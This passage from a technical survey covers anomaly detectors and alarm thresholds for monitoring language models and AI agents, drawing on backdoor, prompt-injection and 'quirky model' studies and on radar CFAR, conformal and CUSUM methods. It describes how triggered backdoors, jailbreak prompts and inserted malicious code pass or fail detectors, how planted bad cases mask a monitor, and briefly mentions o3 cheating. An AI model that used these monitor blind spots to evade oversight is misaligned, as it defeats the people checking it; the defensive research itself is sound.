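where a_c and b_c are two numbers fitted to labelled cases from that cluster. For example, suppose an unsafe case scores 5 in one cluster and a harmless case scores 8 in another. If the labels show that high scores in the first cluster usually come from unsafe cases and those in the second from harmless ones, calibration might add 3 in the first and subtract 3 in the second. The scores become 8 and 5, which is the right order. Using the same positive a and the same b everywhere would change the scores but never their order.

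Many clusters contain few or no labelled cases, so the fitting procedure pulls each cluster's numbers towards those for all labelled cases combined. A new customer's average can similarly be pulled towards the average for all mail agents.

The labelled sample contained 1% of the unsafe cases, 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, and half of the familiar safe ones. The table shows the frequency mask before and after calibration, tested on the remaining cases:

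| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms on unfamiliar work before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2% | 2.6% |

Sensitivity also rose, to between 68.1% and 97.8%. Calibration works this well because unsafe cases and unfamiliar harmless ones tend to fall into different clusters. Half of the unsafe cases fell into between 2 and 9 clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless ones into between 1 and 3, with no cluster in common. The detector uses the labels largely to identify which clusters are dangerous.

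This is an improvement, but the detector no longer learns only from normal cases. One percent of the unsafe cases is roughly 3,100 labelled examples, more than many operators will have. With only about ten labelled examples of each kind, the AUROC was between 0.730 and 0.892. The test also used the same two unfamiliar sources as the calibration, so it didn't measure how the detector would handle a third kind of harmless work. I expect the false alarms would come back until somebody labelled some of that work.

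### Changes from one layer to the next

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a method that needs far less data, using 200 clean cases and no autoencoder. The method assumes that activations change in a regular way from layer to layer when a model handles an ordinary request, and that an attack disturbs this pattern at one or more layers.

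The detector reads the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. If hₗ is the list of activations at layer l, the change to the next layer is

δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ.

The detector then computes a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for each layer,

sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ‖,

where μₗ and σₗ are the mean and standard deviation of each number in δₗ over the clean cases. Dividing by σₗ gives more weight to numbers that normally hardly change. Next, the detector converts each sₗ into standard deviations from its own average over the clean cases, which gives one value zₗ per layer. Finally, it combines the layers with a second Mahalanobis distance, this time with correlations:

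D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)).

Here z̄ is the average of z over the clean cases, and P is the inverse of z's covariance matrix after standard Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

Splitting the calculation in two makes 200 cases enough. The full covariance of one layer of Llama 3 8B has millions of entries, but the covariance between its 32 layers has only 528.

To set the threshold, Min and colleagues score each clean case using a covariance estimated from the other 199, then take the value that 10% of the scores exceed. About 10% of normal cases should therefore raise an alarm, but the average rate on the four models was between 12.5% and 15.7% in the main tests and reached 22% in other tests.

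The excess seems more likely to come from a bias than from chance variation with so few cases, which is Min and colleagues' explanation. Chance should push the rate below 10% about as often as above it, but the rate was above 10% in 53 of the 56 main tests. One possible cause of a bias is that their procedure leaves each case out only when it estimates the covariance between layers. The case still helps to set μₗ and σₗ, so it looks slightly more normal than a new case would.

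The main tests involved backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that are trained into a model and appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Min and colleagues trained seven kinds of backdoor into each of four models, for each of two behaviours: answering with negative sentiment and refusing to answer. They then measured how many triggered inputs got past the detector.

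| Model | Missed, corrupted models excluded | Missed, all models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The first column leaves out two backdoored models, one based on Llama 3 and one on Qwen2.5 14B. Training had gone wrong in both, and the bad behaviour also appeared on clean inputs. Min and colleagues were therefore calibrating the detector on misbehaviour when they used such a model, and it missed about 77% of triggered inputs. Even the best single layer separated clean inputs from triggered ones poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.67.

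The second column seems closer to what users should expect, because the detector is meant for people who don't know whether their model is sound. The argument for excluding these models is that the method assumes a backdoor that stays dormant on clean inputs, and an operator would probably notice a model that misbehaved in ordinary use. A baseline built from o3's cheating runs would fail in the same way as the baselines for these models.

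The detector also responded to attacks on models without backdoors. It flagged between 92% and 100% of prompts that tell the model to play an AI without rules. It was less reliable on plainly worded harmful requests, flagging 27% of them on Llama 3, with a false-alarm rate of 13%, and 92% on Qwen2.5 14B, with a false-alarm rate of 22%. On the plain requests to Llama 3, a supervised detector reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.647 for this one. Llama 3's activations therefore did contain the information needed to recognise these requests, but this detector missed most of them because it measures unusualness, and a harmful request in plain words isn't very unusual.

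### The same inserted code in mail and in programming

The most interesting test of local baselines uses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Min and colleagues took 100 email tasks and 100 programming questions and made a clean version of each, a version with an inserted natural-language instruction, and a version with inserted malicious code. They calibrated the detector separately for each setting, using 80 clean cases at a time and testing on the other 20.

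It caught every instruction in words, on all four models and in both settings. The inserted code gave a different result:

| Model | Inserted code caught in mail | False alarms in mail | Inserted code caught in programming | False alarms in programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 14% | 88% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 14% | 91% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 15% | 100% | 19% |

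Code stands out in an email but not in a programming question. In one programming example on Llama 3, the clean version scored 4.24, below the threshold of 5.57. Adding a command that gives an outsider control of the computer lowered the score to 3.65, so the attack made the case look more normal.

A local baseline is meant to treat code as ordinary where code is common, but this can also make malicious code look ordinary. Scores from the larger Qwen model's activations separated malicious code from harmless code, perhaps because those activations contain more information about what the code does. This result comes from only 100 cases and one collection of attacks.

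Min and colleagues report that calibration on general instructions doesn't carry over to mail or programming, so an operator would need clean cases from each setting for its baseline.

### Models with a known quirk

The tests so far mostly used inputs that someone had deliberately made strange. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) examines a subtler case, testing whether a detector can identify when a model is answering by a bad rule instead of to the best of its ability.

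They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. Each question came with a name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name belonged to an "Alice-like" group, and to use a faulty rule that gave the right answer only some of the time when it belonged to a "Bob-like" group.

The calibration set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other names from each group. A good detector would flag the Bob-like cases and accept the Alice-like ones, even though both were harder than any of the calibration questions.

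The cases used many names because, in an earlier version, every normal case said "Alice", and a detector could succeed by noticing that the name had changed. With more names, detection got worse or stayed the same on every task but one.

Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scores, including Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor (LOF) and sparse autoencoders. None worked across all models and tasks. These are AUROCs for four of the tasks, averaged over detectors:

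| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic with both models. On city populations, they did well with Mistral but no better than chance with Llama, although Llama had learned the quirk. That task was unusually hard in one respect, because in the normal cases the correct answer was always "true" for the easier questions and never "true" for the hard ones. Even a well-behaved model therefore had to do something new in the test, which a detector can't easily distinguish from a fault.

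The detectors seemed to respond whether or not the model's answer was wrong. On Mistral, the LOF detector had an AUROC of 0.841 on questions where Bob's rule happens to give the correct answer and 0.807 where it doesn't. It was apparently detecting something about how the model was set to answer.

Changing the method helped only a little. The AUROCs of the LOF and Mahalanobis detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the two mostly succeeded and failed in the same cases. Results differed more for detectors that estimated how parts of the network affected the answer. These sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed, but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better tests.

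### How much comes from locality

Chen and colleagues' detector differs from a plain Mahalanobis distance in that it compares each case with similar ones and uses a different representation. Their comparisons help to separate the effects of these two differences. The figures are averages over the five larger models, and the sensitivities are calculated from Chen and colleagues' results for each model.

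| Method | Representation | What it compares a case with | AUROC | Sensitivity at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | One overall average | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | Activations | Several overlapping bell curves | 0.903 | 61% |
| CVDD | Output of a small trained network | Nearest of several centres | 0.692 | 38% |
| CVDD with sparse autoencoder | Sparse features | Nearest centre | 0.806 | – |
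| Frequency mask, one per cluster | Sparse features | Nearest centre | 0.790 | – |
| Frequency mask, one for all clusters | Sparse features | Nearest centre | 0.904 | 47% |
| Learned mask, one per cluster | Sparse features | Nearest cluster | 0.909 | 62% |

Changing the representation most clearly improved CVDD, an older method that measures the distance to the nearest of several centres. Replacing its trained network with a sparse autoencoder raised the AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. Restricting the distance to frequently active features also helped, mainly on the two largest models, where it added 0.119 and 0.090.

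But the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.893 with no clusters and no autoencoder. It already gives less weight to directions that vary a lot, which may account for much of what the other methods gain from better features. Johnston and colleagues also found no benefit from sparse features. On Llama 3.1, detectors that used them averaged 0.729 and 0.737, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on ordinary activations. However, their autoencoders came from the model before it learned its quirks, which may have lowered those detectors' scores.

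Making the comparison more local added little. The frequency mask's average AUROC was 0.882 with 10 clusters, only 0.022 lower than with the 50 or 100 that Chen and colleagues chose for the larger models. With 500 clusters it was 0.828, as performance usually drops when contexts are too narrow. LOF, which is local by design, had a similarly small advantage over the Mahalanobis distance, 0.030 on Mistral and 0.021 on Llama 3.1.

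Giving each cluster its own mask by frequency lowered performance to 0.790, compared with 0.904 for a single mask. This is surprising because the features that a cluster uses most describe its safe cases compactly. In Llama 3, 22 directions covered 90% of the variation within a typical cluster, compared with 72 for the safe cases as a whole. The drop may have occurred because scores based on different features aren't comparable, so one threshold can't suit them all. Such a mask also ignores features that the cluster seldom uses, which an unsafe case might activate. The learned masks avoided the drop, but their AUROC was only 0.006 above that of the Gaussian mixture.

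The choice of layer can matter more than any of this. When Chen and colleagues tested the frequency mask against attacks on Llama 3, its AUROC was 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.799 at layer 24. Min and colleagues avoid having to choose a layer by combining all of them. On Qwen2.5 7B, a version of their detector that used only the third-from-last layer missed 14.2% of triggered inputs, compared with 0.9% for the full detector.

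Locality therefore seems to matter most when choosing calibration cases. An operator with no labelled unsafe cases could sensibly start with a Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers, calibrated separately for mail, programming and any other distinct kind of work. Clustering within each kind can wait until there are enough labels to check whether it helps.

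## Setting the alarm threshold from local data

An operator who calibrates a detector separately for mail, programming and other kinds of work has to set a threshold for each. Radar engineers faced a similar problem in the 1960s. A radar aimed at the sea picks up echoes from waves as well as boats, and the waves are much higher in some places than others, so no single threshold suits the whole area.

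Radar engineers use constant false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection to set thresholds from local data. They choose the false-alarm rate, and the radar calculates the threshold for each location from the surrounding echoes.

### A threshold that follows the noise

The radar divides the area it scans into small cells and measures the power of the echo from each. The simplest version, cell averaging, goes back to work by Finn and Johnson in 1968. It has four steps:

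1. Pick the cell to judge, called the cell under test.
2. Skip a few guard cells on either side of it. A large target can spill into these cells, and including them would raise the average.
3. Average the power of N reference cells beyond the guard cells.
4. Multiply this average by a constant, a, and raise an alarm if the cell under test exceeds the result.

The radar then moves one cell and repeats the steps. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025), for example, used 56 reference cells and 25 guard cells.

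In a monitor for AI agents, the cell under test is the session to be judged, and the reference cells are N other sessions in the same context. The guard cells are the sessions just before the one under test. The operator can leave them out of the average because they may be part of the same attack if it runs over several sessions.

### Deriving the multiplier

Suppose the noise power Z in a radar cell follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, so that the chance of Z exceeding t is e^(−t/μ). If μ were known, setting the threshold at μ · ln(1/P) would give a false-alarm rate of P. For P = 0.001, this threshold is 6.9 times the mean.

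The radar knows only the average of N reference cells, which may be too high or too low by chance. If this average is m, a cell that contains only noise exceeds a · m with probability e^(−am/μ). To get the overall false-alarm rate, we average this over all the values that m might take. Each reference cell contributes a factor of e^(−aZ/(Nμ)), which has a mean of 1 / (1 + a/N). The cells are independent, so we can multiply the N factors:

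P = (1 + a/N)^(−N), and therefore a = N(P^(−1/N) − 1).

The false-alarm rate does not depend on the noise level μ, so the same multiplier gives the same rate in calm water and in rough water. Weinberg (2017) explains in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* that this works for any summary of the reference cells that doubles when all of them double.

### What a small window costs

The multiplier a has to be larger when N is small, to allow for averages that are too low by chance. For N = 8 and P = 0.001, P^(−1/8) is 2.371, so a is 8 × 1.371 = 10.97.

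A higher threshold also misses more targets. Take a target whose echo fluctuates, so that the power in its cell is exponential too, and let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, the target's average power divided by the noise. The mean power in the cell is then 1 + S times the noise, and the sensitivity is

(1 + a / (N(1 + S)))^(−N).

With S = 10 and N = 8, this is (1 + 1.371/11)^(−8) = 0.39. The last column below gives the false-alarm rate when an engineer ignores the uncertainty and uses 6.9.

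| Reference cells | Multiplier for P = 0.001 | Sensitivity at S = 10 | False-alarm rate with a multiplier of 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.97 | 0.39 | 0.69% |
| 16 | 8.64 | 0.46 | 0.32% |
| 32 | 7.71 | 0.50 | 0.19% |
| Noise level known | 6.91 | 0.53 | 0.10% |

Even with a known noise level, the radar misses nearly half of these targets, because a fluctuating target often returns a weak echo. The rest of the shortfall, which radar engineers call CFAR loss, comes from having to estimate the noise. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) describes this loss as the extra signal strength needed to keep the same sensitivity. With 8 reference cells, S would have to rise from 10 to about 16 to restore the sensitivity to 0.53.

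A larger window reduces the loss, but it can't grow forever. *GLRT based Adaptive-Thresholding for CFAR-Detection of Pareto-Target in Pareto-Distributed Clutter* (2020) points out that a very large window no longer follows changes in the background, which was the reason for using a local threshold at all. An operator choosing how wide to make a context faces the same trade-off. (A monitor whose reference cases lie in the past must also decide how quickly to replace them.)

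### Anomalies inside the window

The derivation assumed that every reference cell contains only noise. If one of them contains an anomaly, the average rises and the threshold rises with it. This can hide an anomaly in the cell under test, an effect called masking.

Suppose the noise level is 1, N is 8, and one reference cell contains an anomaly with a power of 30. The average rises from about 1 to (7 + 30) / 8 = 4.6, and the threshold from 11 to about 51. A second anomaly with a power of 30 in the cell under test now raises no alarm. When the radar later tests the first anomaly, the second is in the window, so the radar misses both. The local outlier factor had a similar weakness, because repeated anomalies became one another's neighbours.

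For fluctuating targets with S = 10, sensitivity falls from 0.39 to 0.19 when the window of 8 contains one equally strong target, and to 0.09 when it contains two.

The usual remedy is to replace the average with an order statistic. The radar sorts the N reference cells by power and multiplies the k-th smallest by a constant, so the highest N − k cells have no direct effect on the threshold. For exponential noise, the false-alarm rate is the product of k fractions,

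P = N/(N + a) · (N − 1)/(N − 1 + a) · … · (N − k + 1)/(N − k + 1 + a).

With N = 8, k = 6 and P = 0.001, the multiplier comes to 11.1. The table compares the sensitivity of the two methods at S = 10 when some reference cells contain anomalies so strong that they always rank highest:

| Very strong anomalies in the window | Cell averaging | Sixth smallest of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
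| 1 | Near 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Near 0 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Using the order statistic reduces sensitivity somewhat when the window contains no anomalies, and the method fails when there are more than N − k, so the operator has to guess how many to expect. Weinberg simulated both methods with 32 reference cells and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Strong interference seriously reduced the sensitivity of cell averaging, while a detector that used the second-highest reference cell lost less.

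Both methods work poorly when the window covers two different backgrounds. Suppose the noise is ten times as strong on one side of a line as on the other, and the cell under test lies just inside the noisy side, with four reference cells on each side. With cell averaging, the false-alarm rate is 1.9%, or 19 times the intended rate. Just across the line, the false-alarm rate is less than one in a million, but the radar would miss most targets there. Weinberg's simulations show the same jump in the false-alarm rate for both methods. A monitor would have this problem if half of its reference sessions came from mail agents and half from coding agents.

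### When the noise has a different shape

The multiplier also depends on the noise being exponential. Makovetskyi and Thomsen (2026), in *Restoring CFAR Validity for Single-Channel IoT Sensor Streams*, simulated a case where it wasn't. Their sensors monitor a perimeter, each taking 100 readings a second, grouped into 1.28-second frames. A sensor has no neighbouring cells to use, so the detector compares each frame with 32 recent ones, leaving out one frame as a guard.

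The false-alarm rate was set at 0.001 per frame, which should give about 2.8 false alarms an hour. Cell averaging produced about 43 an hour per sensor, even after alarms close together were merged. Real events occurred only about once an hour, so nearly all the alarms were false.

The score for a frame was its total energy, the sum of 128 squared readings. A sum of this many terms follows a bell curve, not an exponential distribution. If the noise power is 1 per reading, the mean is 128 and the standard deviation is 16. The threshold is 7.71 × 128 = 987, about 54 standard deviations above the mean, so noise alone would never raise an alarm. Makovetskyi and Thomsen conclude that the alarms came from interference, such as mains hum and bursts from digital circuits. The chosen rate of 0.001 therefore did not affect the number of alarms.

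Their explanation may be incomplete, because on their stated settings the strongest interference would raise a frame's energy to about six times the noise level, short of the 7.7 times needed. But the formula clearly didn't control the false-alarm rate. The order-statistic version did little better, with 37 false alarms an hour, because it used the same frame energy.

The researchers' own detector measures energy separately at each frequency, where the noise is exponential, and it raised no false alarms. However, they designed both the detector and the simulation, and they ran the other detectors at published settings without tuning them. According to their curves, cell averaging with a retuned threshold would have caught nearly all events at about one false alarm an hour.

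An anomaly score for a language model is also often a sum, for instance over the tokens of a reply or the layers of the model, and its distribution may have any shape. An operator should count the radar formula's false alarms on fresh normal cases before relying on it.

### Making one threshold fit every context

Instead of moving the threshold, a designer can change the score so that one threshold suits every context. Diskin, Beer and colleagues (2022), in *CFARnet*, give a formal definition of this property. Let T(x) be the score of a case x, and let z stand for the unknown conditions, such as the noise level. The detector has a constant false-alarm rate if, for every threshold γ, the probability

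P(T(x) > γ | x is normal, conditions z)

is the same for all z. In other words, the scores of normal cases must have the same distribution under all conditions. The definition places no requirement on the scores of anomalies.

The running example is a set of measurements x₁, x₂ and so on. A target adds the same amount to each, and the strength of the noise is unknown. The score (Σxᵢ)² grows with the noise, so it needs a different threshold for each noise level. Dividing the score by Σxᵢ² removes this dependence, because doubling every measurement leaves the ratio unchanged. Measuring a session's distance from its own group's mean in standard deviations has a similar purpose, but it meets the definition only if the groups' distributions also have the same shape.

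A neural network trained to detect targets doesn't usually have a constant false-alarm rate. In most of the experiments in *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (Diskin, Okun and Wiesel, 2022), the learned detectors separated targets from noise about as well as classical methods, but their false-alarm rates changed significantly with the conditions.

CFARnet adds a penalty during training. The network minimises

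classification error + λ · Σ d(T under z, T under z′),

where d measures how far apart two distributions of normal scores are, the sum covers pairs of conditions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In three simulated experiments, the penalty made the false-alarm rate nearly constant, at a small cost in accuracy. When the rate had to stay below 1% under all conditions, the network with the penalty did better than the same network without it.

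The method requires generating training data under any chosen conditions, which is easy for simulated noise but hard for a mail agent's normal traffic. Diskin and colleagues also found it difficult to keep the false-alarm rate constant when it was very low, and a monitor that checks thousands of sessions a day needs a very low one.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, because it uses only the rank of a score. Suppose that a calibration set contains n normal cases, and that a new case has a score of s. Its p-value is

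p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. For example, if two of 99 normal mail sessions score at least as high as the new session, p is 3/100 = 0.03. The monitor then raises an alarm at α = 0.05, but not at α = 0.01.

If the new session is normal, nothing distinguishes it from the 99 others, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of being in the top five and raising an alarm at α = 0.05. Ties can only make alarms rarer. For normal cases, P(p ≤ α) ≤ α whatever detector produced the scores, as Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) set out in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. Without ties, the false-alarm rate is also within 1/(n + 1) of α.

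*Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection in tabular data, treats this calculation as a step that can be applied to any score. A detector with random scores would also have the right false-alarm rate, but its sensitivity would be no higher than α.

### How many calibration cases a threshold needs

With n calibration cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which a new case gets when it scores higher than all of them. At α = 0.001, the monitor can raise an alarm only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.001, so it needs at least 999 calibration cases.

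An operator who calibrates 20 contexts separately needs 20 × 999 = 19,980 normal cases, assuming each context supplies an equal share. If one context makes up only 1% of traffic, the operator has to collect about 99,900 cases before that context has 999.

The radar formula could set a threshold for the same false-alarm rate from 8 reference cells because it assumes an exponential distribution, which gives the shape of the tail far beyond the values in those cells. The sensor simulation shows what can happen when that assumption is wrong. The conformal method needs far more data because the rare high scores must appear in the data itself.

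Even with 999 cases, the false-alarm rate depends partly on which cases the operator happened to collect. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. An operator has only one, and it may be an "unlucky" one that produces too many false alarms for as long as it is in use.

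If the calibration cases are independent and there are no ties, we can calculate how often the true false-alarm rate is more than twice the intended rate. With n = 999 and α = 0.001, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The true rate exceeds 0.002 if none of the 999 cases falls in the top 0.2% of normal scores. The probability of this is 0.998^999, or about 14%, so it would happen to about one operator in seven. With 9,999 cases, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the probability falls to about 0.5%.

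Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value. The operator chooses a small probability, δ, and the guarantee holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. These p-values sometimes reduce sensitivity.

### Exchangeability

The ranking argument requires the calibration cases and the new normal case to be exchangeable, which means every order of them is equally likely. Independent cases from one distribution are exchangeable, and some dependent cases are too, such as cards dealt from a shuffled deck.

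Drift breaks exchangeability. If sessions grow longer each month, a new session is more likely than an old one to be the longest, and the false-alarm rate rises above α. Clustered cases can also break it. If 999 calibration sessions come from only ten customers, a session from an eleventh customer isn't interchangeable with them, and as a sample of how customers vary, the calibration set is closer to 10 cases than to 999.

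Using the same cases for training and calibration also breaks it, because the detector has already adapted to those cases and they look more normal than new ones would. This may be why the layer-by-layer detector of Min and colleagues raised too many false alarms. The standard procedure, split conformal, avoids this by training the detector on one part of the normal data and calibrating it on the rest.

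### Bad cases in the calibration set

Masking affects conformal p-values too. Suppose an operator uses 999 calibration sessions and α = 0.02, and 50 of the sessions are undetected attacks with the highest scores. The threshold is then the 20th-highest score, which belongs to an attack. Normal sessions almost never raise an alarm, and a new attack of the same kind has only a 20/51 chance, or about 39%, of raising one.

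The guarantee still holds here because the false-alarm rate is below 2%, but the monitor misses most attacks. Bashari and colleagues proved that contamination lowers the false-alarm rate whenever bad cases tend to score higher than normal ones, and observed the effect on nine datasets. If an attacker can plant bad cases with unusually low scores, contamination can instead raise the false-alarm rate above α.

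Deleting all the highest calibration scores would remove some normal cases too, making the threshold too low and pushing the false alarm rate above α. Bashari and colleagues instead have people label a limited number of the highest-scoring cases, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed anomalies. This raised sensitivity in their experiments, most of all when α was low and the calibration set contained few anomalies. Most operators should be able to review 50 sessions, and doing so seems a better use of effort than labelling sessions at random.

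### A guarantee for each context

A false-alarm rate can be correct overall but wrong in every context, even with constant false-alarm-rate detection. *Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field of Interferers* (2025) studies radars surrounded by randomly placed sources of interference, and argues that the usual threshold fixes only the average rate over all possible arrangements of those sources. The rate for a radar in one place may be very different.

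The operator can control the false-alarm rate in a context by calculating each p-value only from calibration cases in that context. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) compared it with pooled calibration on data divided into six bins, where the background rose from one bin to the next. The average p-value of normal cases should be 0.5. With pooled calibration, it was 0.66 in the lowest bin and 0.33 in the highest, so normal cases in the highest bin looked too anomalous. With separate calibration, it was 0.5 in every bin.

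*GridAnchor* (2026) applies this to AI agents that run energy systems. It checks the claims in the agents' messages and calibrates separately for each of six classes of claim, including load, voltage and storage. The guarantee requires exchangeability only within each class, so voltage claims can score much higher than load claims without causing false alarms.

GridAnchor flags a message if it flags any claim in it. A message with 30 normal claims, each tested independently at α = 0.05, would have a 79% chance of a false alarm. GridAnchor therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from all the messages in a step and finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most q · i/m. It then flags the i claims with the smallest p-values. The constant q limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. With 30 claims and q = 0.05, a single bad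 claim needs a p-value of 0.05/30 or less to be flagged, which is possible only with at least 599 calibration cases in its class.

### Why no guarantee can cover every context

Ideally, the false-alarm rate would be at most α in every context, however narrow. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why this cannot be achieved without assumptions about the data.

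Their results concern prediction intervals. In their example, a doctor predicts how far a patient's blood pressure will fall, and the prediction is right for 95% of patients overall. It could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it is right more often for the others. To apply the results to a monitor, let x be the context, such as the exact length of a request, and let the interval be the range of behaviour that the monitor accepts in that context. A normal case outside the interval is then a false alarm.

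Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, had already shown that an exact guarantee at every value of a continuous x requires intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x. This is because the calibration set almost certainly has no case with the same x as the new case. Without assumptions, normal behaviour at that x could be completely different from behaviour at nearby values, so any finite limit might be wrong.

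A monitor that flags 5% of cases at random, regardless of what the agent does, meets the requirement because its false-alarm rate is 5% in every context. Its sensitivity is also 5%.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, that the false-alarm rate be at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A simple way to meet it is to lower the overall rate to α · δ. Even if all the false alarms fell in one group with share δ, that group's rate would be αδ/δ = α. They proved that no method can do essentially better in terms of the average width of the intervals.

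To keep the false-alarm rate at α = 0.001 within every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, the overall rate has to be 0.00005, which takes 19,999 calibration cases. In the radar example with a known noise level, this would raise the threshold from 6.9 to 9.9 times that level and lower the sensitivity from 0.53 to 0.41.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds in every context, but a monitor may still perform well in most contexts. If normal behaviour changes smoothly with the length of the request, calibration cases of similar length are a good guide. The operator should test this assumption before relying on it.

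### Fixing the groups in advance

The guarantee can be achieved if the operator defines the groups beforehand. If the groups don't overlap, calibrating each one separately gives each an exact guarantee. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends this to other measures of error, with each group's threshold depending only on that group's calibration cases. The groups can be clusters found by an algorithm if the operator finds them using separate data and fixes them before calibrating.

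Groups may also overlap, as when a session belongs to both "mail agents" and "new customers". Barber and colleagues' method calculates a limit for each group and applies the most lenient limit of the groups containing the case. This meets the requirement for every group but makes the alarm somewhat less sensitive.

The collection of groups must be simple relative to the amount of data. If an operator wants a guarantee for every spherical neighbourhood in the 4,096-dimensional activation space of Llama 3 8B, Barber and colleagues' bound implies that with 2,047 or fewer cases they can't do better than lowering the overall false-alarm rate, which misses more anomalies. A detector that compares each case with its nearest neighbours may still detect anomalies well, but it can't guarantee a false-alarm rate for each neighbourhood from so little data.

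A guaranteed false-alarm rate for the chosen groups doesn't extend to other groups. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), which classifies the spectra of astronomical objects, calibrated each class separately to a 5% false-alarm rate (α = 0.05). Among normal spectra with high anomaly scores, the rate was closer to 25%. Some of this is unavoidable because high scores trigger alarms, but an astronomer who mostly looks at such spectra would see many more false alarms than the 5% target suggests.

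Small groups still give unstable thresholds. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) makes them more stable by moving them towards the overall threshold, much as a new customer's average can be pulled towards the average for all mail agents. A blended threshold no longer carries the exact guarantee for its group, but 50 sessions from a new customer are too few for that guarantee at α = 0.001 anyway, so blending is a reasonable choice until more sessions arrive.

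## Adding up weak evidence over time

A threshold tests each case separately, so it can miss a small change that persists. Suppose a mail agent's average rises from 4 tool calls a session to 5. If the standard deviation is 1, few individual sessions will look unusual, and the operator may not notice the change for weeks.

Ten mildly odd sessions can be stronger evidence of a change than one very odd session. If we treat the counts as a bell curve with a mean of 4 calls and a standard deviation of 1, about one normal session in 740 has 7 or more calls. The average of ten independent sessions has a standard deviation of only 1/√10, or about 0.32, so an average of 5 calls is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. An average at least that high happens by chance in only about one group of ten in 1,300.

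Nobody knows in advance which ten sessions to average, because the change can begin at any time. Factory engineers had the same problem with machines that slowly went out of adjustment, and their solution works for any series of scores.

### From the Shewhart rule to the cumulative sum

Walter Shewhart developed the first control charts at Bell Labs in the 1920s. A case's z is the number of standard deviations between its score and the baseline mean. The Shewhart rule uses only the current case and raises an alarm when z is beyond a fixed limit, usually 3, in either direction.

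An obvious alternative is to keep a running total of z. But as Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, explains, the variance of this total grows with every case. Even if nothing changes, the total wanders further and further from zero. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a version that avoids this, now known as the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0.

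The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit, h. Subtracting k makes the sum drift downwards while cases are normal, so only a run of high scores can push it up. The reset at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a large negative total that a real change would first have to cancel.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through 15 simulated measurements. After the seventh, the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the first 12 cases give:

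| Case | z | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (first after the change) | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
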